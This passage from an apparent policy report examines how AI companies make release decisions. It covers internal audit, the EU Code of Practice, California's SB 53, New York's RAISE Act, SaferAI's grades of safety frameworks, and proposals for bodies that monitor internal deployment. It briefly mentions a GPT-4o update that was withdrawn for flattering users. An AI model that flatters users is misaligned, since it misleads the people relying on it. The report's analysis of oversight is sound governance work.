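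The FDA's records still had large gaps. Investigators found at least 66 calls and email exchanges with Biogen for which the agency had no official record, and Biogen itself had kept the notes of the working-group meetings. NASA's records on Challenger were worse, with readiness reviews for the flight that filled several inches of paper but never mentioned the O-ring problem. The Rogers Commission could reconstruct the teleconference because it could question the participants.

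### How far the comparison with AI goes

Rosenbacke and colleagues, Feakins and colleagues, and Ziosi and colleagues all compare AI with older industries, but those industries often work under different rules. Biogen could not sell aducanumab until the FDA agreed. An American AI company generally needs no such permission to release a model, as the White House insisted about GPT-5.6. NASA in 1986 was closer to an AI company in this respect, because it decided whether to launch its own vehicle.

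Drug regulation also has agreed standards of evidence. Biogen had to specify in advance what its trials would measure and what would count as success, which is why the FDA's statisticians could object precisely. An AI developer usually chooses both the test and the passing score. Copying the FDA's committees without comparable standards might lead to public votes on questions that nobody knows how to answer.

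Ziosi and colleagues object to safety cases on the grounds that nobody can foresee every risk, and the same objection applies to comparisons with drugs and rockets. A drug has an intended effect and a defined group of patients, and a booster joint has one function. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and some people will deliberately misuse it. NASA could not recall Challenger after launch, but a company can sometimes withdraw a hosted model within days, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o.

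Both cases are also famous because the decisions turned out badly or looked indefensible. Managers often overrule cautious advisers without harm, and no commission investigates those decisions. An executive therefore can't use these two cases to estimate how often advisers are right. The cases are much better evidence of how a warning can fail to reach the person who decides.

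## Laws and proposals for separating the roles

At Marshall in 1986, the official responsible for checking the shuttle hardware reported to the director who oversaw its development. Most listed companies now try to avoid such arrangements with the three lines model, a standard way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who make the product and manage its risks. The second line is specialists, such as risk managers and compliance lawyers, who support the first line but also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, a team that checks everyone else's work and reports to the board of directors, not to management.

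European rules for AI developers follow this approach closely. The laws in California and New York mostly let companies divide the roles as they like, as long as they publish their arrangements and keep to them.

### The three lines at an AI company

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) assigned each line to particular jobs. Research leads and product managers would form the first line, preferably under one executive, because splitting the responsibility can dilute it. The legal team and the risk managers, led by a chief risk officer, would form the second. Schuett would generally keep technical safety and policy teams out of the second line, because they rarely regard risk management as their job. Internal auditors would form the third line. In 2022 the large technology companies already had internal auditors, who often neglected AI's risks to society, while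 research companies such as OpenAI usually had none.

The model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% said their organisations followed it. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. This is weak evidence that the model would prevent catastrophes, so the case for using it at AI companies rests mainly on argument.

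Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, made that argument in detail. Outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. An internal auditor can tell them how far to trust the chief risk officer's assessment of the risk. The auditor could examine how the company chose its tests and sit in on discussions of the results to challenge convenient interpretations. When a safety framework calls for a costly pause, the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. An auditor could interview them and read their documents to check whether they had followed the framework in substance as well as form. Staff who feared retaliation could also take their concerns to the auditors, who don't answer to management.

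Schuett concedes that audits add friction, that managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on how good the individual auditors are. Schuett also doubts that anyone can tell what an internal auditor would have changed in OpenAI's 2023 board crisis.

### The line missing at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the research and product teams form the first line, under the chief executive. The Safety Advisory Group acts as a second line, but a weak one, because the chief executive appoints its members and can decide without them. The Preparedness Framework does not provide for internal auditors, who would report to the board's Safety and Security Committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI 0% for internal audit.

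OpenAI may well have auditors who check its accounts or its security, but no published role includes telling the committee whether the release process works as described. In 2022 an auditor could have told OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. An auditor today could count how often the chief executive has overruled the Safety Advisory Group and check whether the committee knew about each case.

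The assessors that OpenAI embedded in November 2026 can do some of this work, but Apollo's placement lasts only four months. Schuett regards outside auditors as a complement to internal ones, because outsiders may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and their audits usually cover a single point in time.

An internal audit team would also have to choose what to examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. An audit of the model can directly delay a release, needs scarce specialists and goes out of date quickly as people find new jailbreaks. An audit of systems, such as access controls and monitoring, causes less delay. An audit of governance covers release decisions, escalation and the power to override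 advice. It costs the least, delays releases the least and stays valid the longest, because companies rarely change their decision structures.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models were coming out about every 110 days. At that rate, an auditor who examined one model a year would see fewer than a third of them. A yearly governance audit would cover the process behind all of them. It would also suit OpenAI best, because several outside organisations already test its models, but none is known to check what happens to overruled advice.

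### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, broadly those that could harm society on a large scale. A developer can show that it complies by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU's AI Office published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

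The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In its model arrangement, a board committee or another independent body oversees the process. The executives who run research or product development own the risk. Another executive, who runs neither, supports and monitors those executives. The head of internal audit, or someone in a similar position, gives the overseers assurance that the whole process is adequate.

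The requirement for a separate monitor would fit poorly with Anthropic's structure, because its Responsible Scaling Officer both approved releases and oversaw compliance. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, was also the company's chief science officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* could not determine whether the post belonged to the first line or the second. Anthropic could meet the Code's model arrangement by giving the monitoring to someone else, and it may already have done so for its European compliance.

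The Code lets companies adapt the arrangement to their size and structure. Gomez and colleagues point out that companies can choose whether employees or outsiders provide the assurance, as long as the results reach the board or an equivalent body. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Act* (2025), warned that the Code's detailed guidelines might conflict with the way companies already assign responsibility. Such a conflict could arise at OpenAI, where, according to its documents, an Irish board oversees systemic risk in Europe while the chief executive in California decides on releases.

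The Code is stricter on risk acceptance than most of the companies' own frameworks. A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, build in a safety margin and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The model that scored 67% against a 70% trigger would be a hard case, because the three-point gap was smaller than the measurement's standard error and could hardly count as a safety margin. But the company still chooses the tiers and judges whether the risk is acceptable.

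Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found no one suitable. The company chooses and normally pays the evaluators, who cannot block the release. However, the company must tell the AI Office how it decided to proceed and whether the evaluators' findings influenced the decision. If the Code had applied to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to explain to a regulator what it did with Apollo's advice.

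The AI Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can demand information, gain access to models and order recalls from August 2026. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or recall against a frontier developer.

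### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. The law does not specify who should decide whether to release or use the model, and it does not require an internal auditor or a chief risk officer.

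Before or when it releases a new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. This rule would have changed several 2025 releases. xAI could not lawfully have launched Grok 4 six weeks before publishing anything about its tests. Google might have argued that its "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro was exempt, because the law excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that argument would have been weak for a model open to hundreds of millions of people. SpaceXAI may already have broken the rule. Its card for Grok 4.5 is dated five days after the model's public release in July 2026, so the company was late if it had published nothing else by launch day.

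SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to California's attorney general, federal authorities or someone with authority inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must offer an anonymous internal channel and, in most cases, pass reports to its officers and directors at least every quarter.

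Overruling OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not violate the company's Preparedness Framework, but under SB 53 safety staff could still report the danger itself. The law's protection is narrow, however. It would probably not have covered the staff who thought GPT-4o's April 2025 update was too flattering, because that harm fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. It also would not have covered the members of OpenAI's well-being council, because they are outside advisers.

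New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version the legislature passed in June would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. New York is also setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, but the act lacks California's protection for whistleblowers.

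| | EU AI Act, with the Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, alongside a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| In force from | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
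| Can the regulator stop a release? | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No | No |
| Enforcement so far | None announced | None announced; a complaint about OpenAI is public | Not yet in force |

In its California complaint, the Midas Project alleges that OpenAI released models without the risk tiers it had promised. The complaint is a useful first test because the law forbids failing to follow a published framework, so the attorney general can assess it without deciding whether GPT-6 Astra was safe.

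In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 others on how to put SB 53 into practice. They explain that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. This approach lets California learn about the risks before it writes stricter rules. They add that the state still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which includes people who can tell whether companies' disclosures are true.

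Such people are in short supply, and the companies also want to hire them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI. Another author moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. Illinois and New York have since adopted an approach similar to California's.

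### Grading what the companies have written

SB 53 holds companies to their own frameworks, so its effect depends on what the companies write in them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scored 0% if the company did not mention it, 25% or 50% if it was partly developed, and 100% if it was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers proposed the scores and two others reviewed them.

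Governance made up a quarter of the total. Within it, decision-making counted for 25%. Challenge, audit and board oversight counted for 20% each, risk culture for 10% and transparency for 5%. The table gives the scores most relevant to who owns, challenges and checks a release decision.

| Company | Named risk owners | Protocol for release decisions | People who can challenge management | Internal audit | External audit | Governance overall |
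|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| G42 | 0% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 90% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 50% | 21% |
| xAI | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Meta | 10% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 12% |

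Most companies did well on the protocol for release decisions but badly on everything that might restrain the person who makes them, and few had assigned anyone else to challenge those decisions. SaferAI also calculated that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%. Most of the measures that companies lack are therefore already in some other company's framework. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, so its scores for that company warrant some caution.

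SaferAI acknowledges that such grades cannot show whether a company does more in private than it publishes, or whether it will break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card. The criteria also measure whether a process exists, not how good it is. OpenAI earned 90% for its board's safety committee, although no published rule requires managers to tell the committee when they have overruled their advisers. Meta earned 75% for its release protocol without naming the leadership team that decides.

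The totals are an even weaker guide to who could stop a dangerous release. Internal audit makes up half of the audit score, which is a fifth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so internal audit counts for only 2.5% of a company's overall grade. If OpenAI set up a perfect internal audit team, its overall grade would rise from 33% to about 36% and pass Anthropic's 34%, even though nobody at OpenAI would have gained the power to delay a model. Anthropic's grade also predates its 2026 policy.

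The individual comparisons are more useful than the ranking, particularly when a framework changes. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might approve its plans, but the next version mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them fuller versions of what it publishes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no clear justification for either change. Laws like SB 53 could encourage companies to weaken more of their commitments, because they can be fined for breaking them.

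### Boards, verifiers and an industry body

Most of these rules focus on public release, but a model can do harm while only its developer is using it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from Apollo Research, proposes two bodies for that stage. An Internal Deployment Team would monitor how staff and automated systems use the most advanced models. A separate Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise the decisions to use them. Both would enforce the company's safety framework and its rules on who may have access.

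Since Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies, the developer would presumably appoint and pay both bodies. To enforce access rules, the bodies would need the power to refuse access, so they could block at least some internal uses. Their independence would depend on who could dismiss the board's members. If the chief executive could, the board would have much the same weakness as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. SB 53 already requires frameworks to cover internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed American and European laws and found that in most cases "deploy" could be read to cover more than a public or commercial release.

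Another design relies on private verification bodies that the state licenses. Under SB 813, as introduced in California in 2025, the attorney general would have designated these bodies, and developers could have chosen to have their models certified. Certification would have given a developer some protection from lawsuits over injuries. A verifier could have denied a developer this protection by refusing certification, but it could not have blocked a release. The developer would probably have paid for the verification, as companies pay their financial auditors. Developers might shop around for the most lenient verifier, so the system would work only if the attorney general was willing to withdraw licences.

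OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it, Google and Anthropic were working on their own AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

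The authority is modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA's members pay for it, but a federal agency supervises it, and most firms that deal with the public have to belong to it. It can fine brokers and expel them from the business. The AI companies have not announced comparable powers for their authority, and there is no sign that it could block a release. The companies would presumably pay for it, but nobody has explained how. It does not appear to have launched yet.

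A working group has been discussing who might lead the authority. Li's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject unusually well, but both would have conflicts of interest. METR might need the authority to certify it as an auditor, and Christiano's board oversees one of the companies that the authority would set standards for.

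The working group had also not decided whether the authority should run tests itself, which might duplicate the work of the Commerce Department's centre. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of the first round of assessments, and that some in the industry fear the standards could become a barrier to competitors. The authority could still usefully agree on what a pre-release test has to include, which no company can settle alone. It would be a weaker check on the companies under scrutiny than the EU's rules are, because those companies would have created it and could presumably leave.

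### Delay and divided responsibility

Companies racing to release models worry that anyone with a veto will slow them down. Internal auditing, SB 53 and the planned standards authority would not involve a veto, so they would mostly take up companies' staff time. A veto would delay releases, but perhaps not by much. If a safety officer held up one launch in ten for two weeks, the average delay would be 1.4 days per model, compared with about 110 days between major releases. That figure leaves out the time that every launch might spend waiting for approval. An understaffed checker could delay every model without objecting to any, as the Commerce Department's small testing centre might. Checkers would therefore need enough staff and a deadline.

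A permanent veto also puts its holder under pressure, as Thiokol found on the evening before the Challenger launch. A short hold might be safer. For example, the head of the evaluation team could have the right to delay a model's release by two weeks, after which the release could go ahead unless the board extended the delay. The executive would still make the decision, though somewhat later, and the board would hear the objection while it could still act on it.

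The worry that adding checkers makes it less clear who is responsible is harder to answer. Schuett quotes a common criticism of the three lines model, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In the staged release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI and the government could each have blamed the other if a preview customer had misused the model. A veto makes the problem worse if executives treat the absence of an objection as proof of safety.

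Someone can check a release decision without sharing responsibility for it. An evaluator can be responsible for the accuracy of its findings, an officer with the power to delay a release for whether they use that power, and the executive who launches the model for accepting the risk. NASA's technical authority works roughly this way, because the programme manager still accepts the risk after the independent officials have agreed to it. Companies could add a rule that silence from a checker never counts as approval.

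Some executives would still feel less responsible once a checker had raised no objection. Removing the checkers would not solve this, because an executive who never hears an objection can avoid responsibility by pleading ignorance. After the Challenger accident, Aldrich could truthfully testify that nobody had told him about the engineers' warning.
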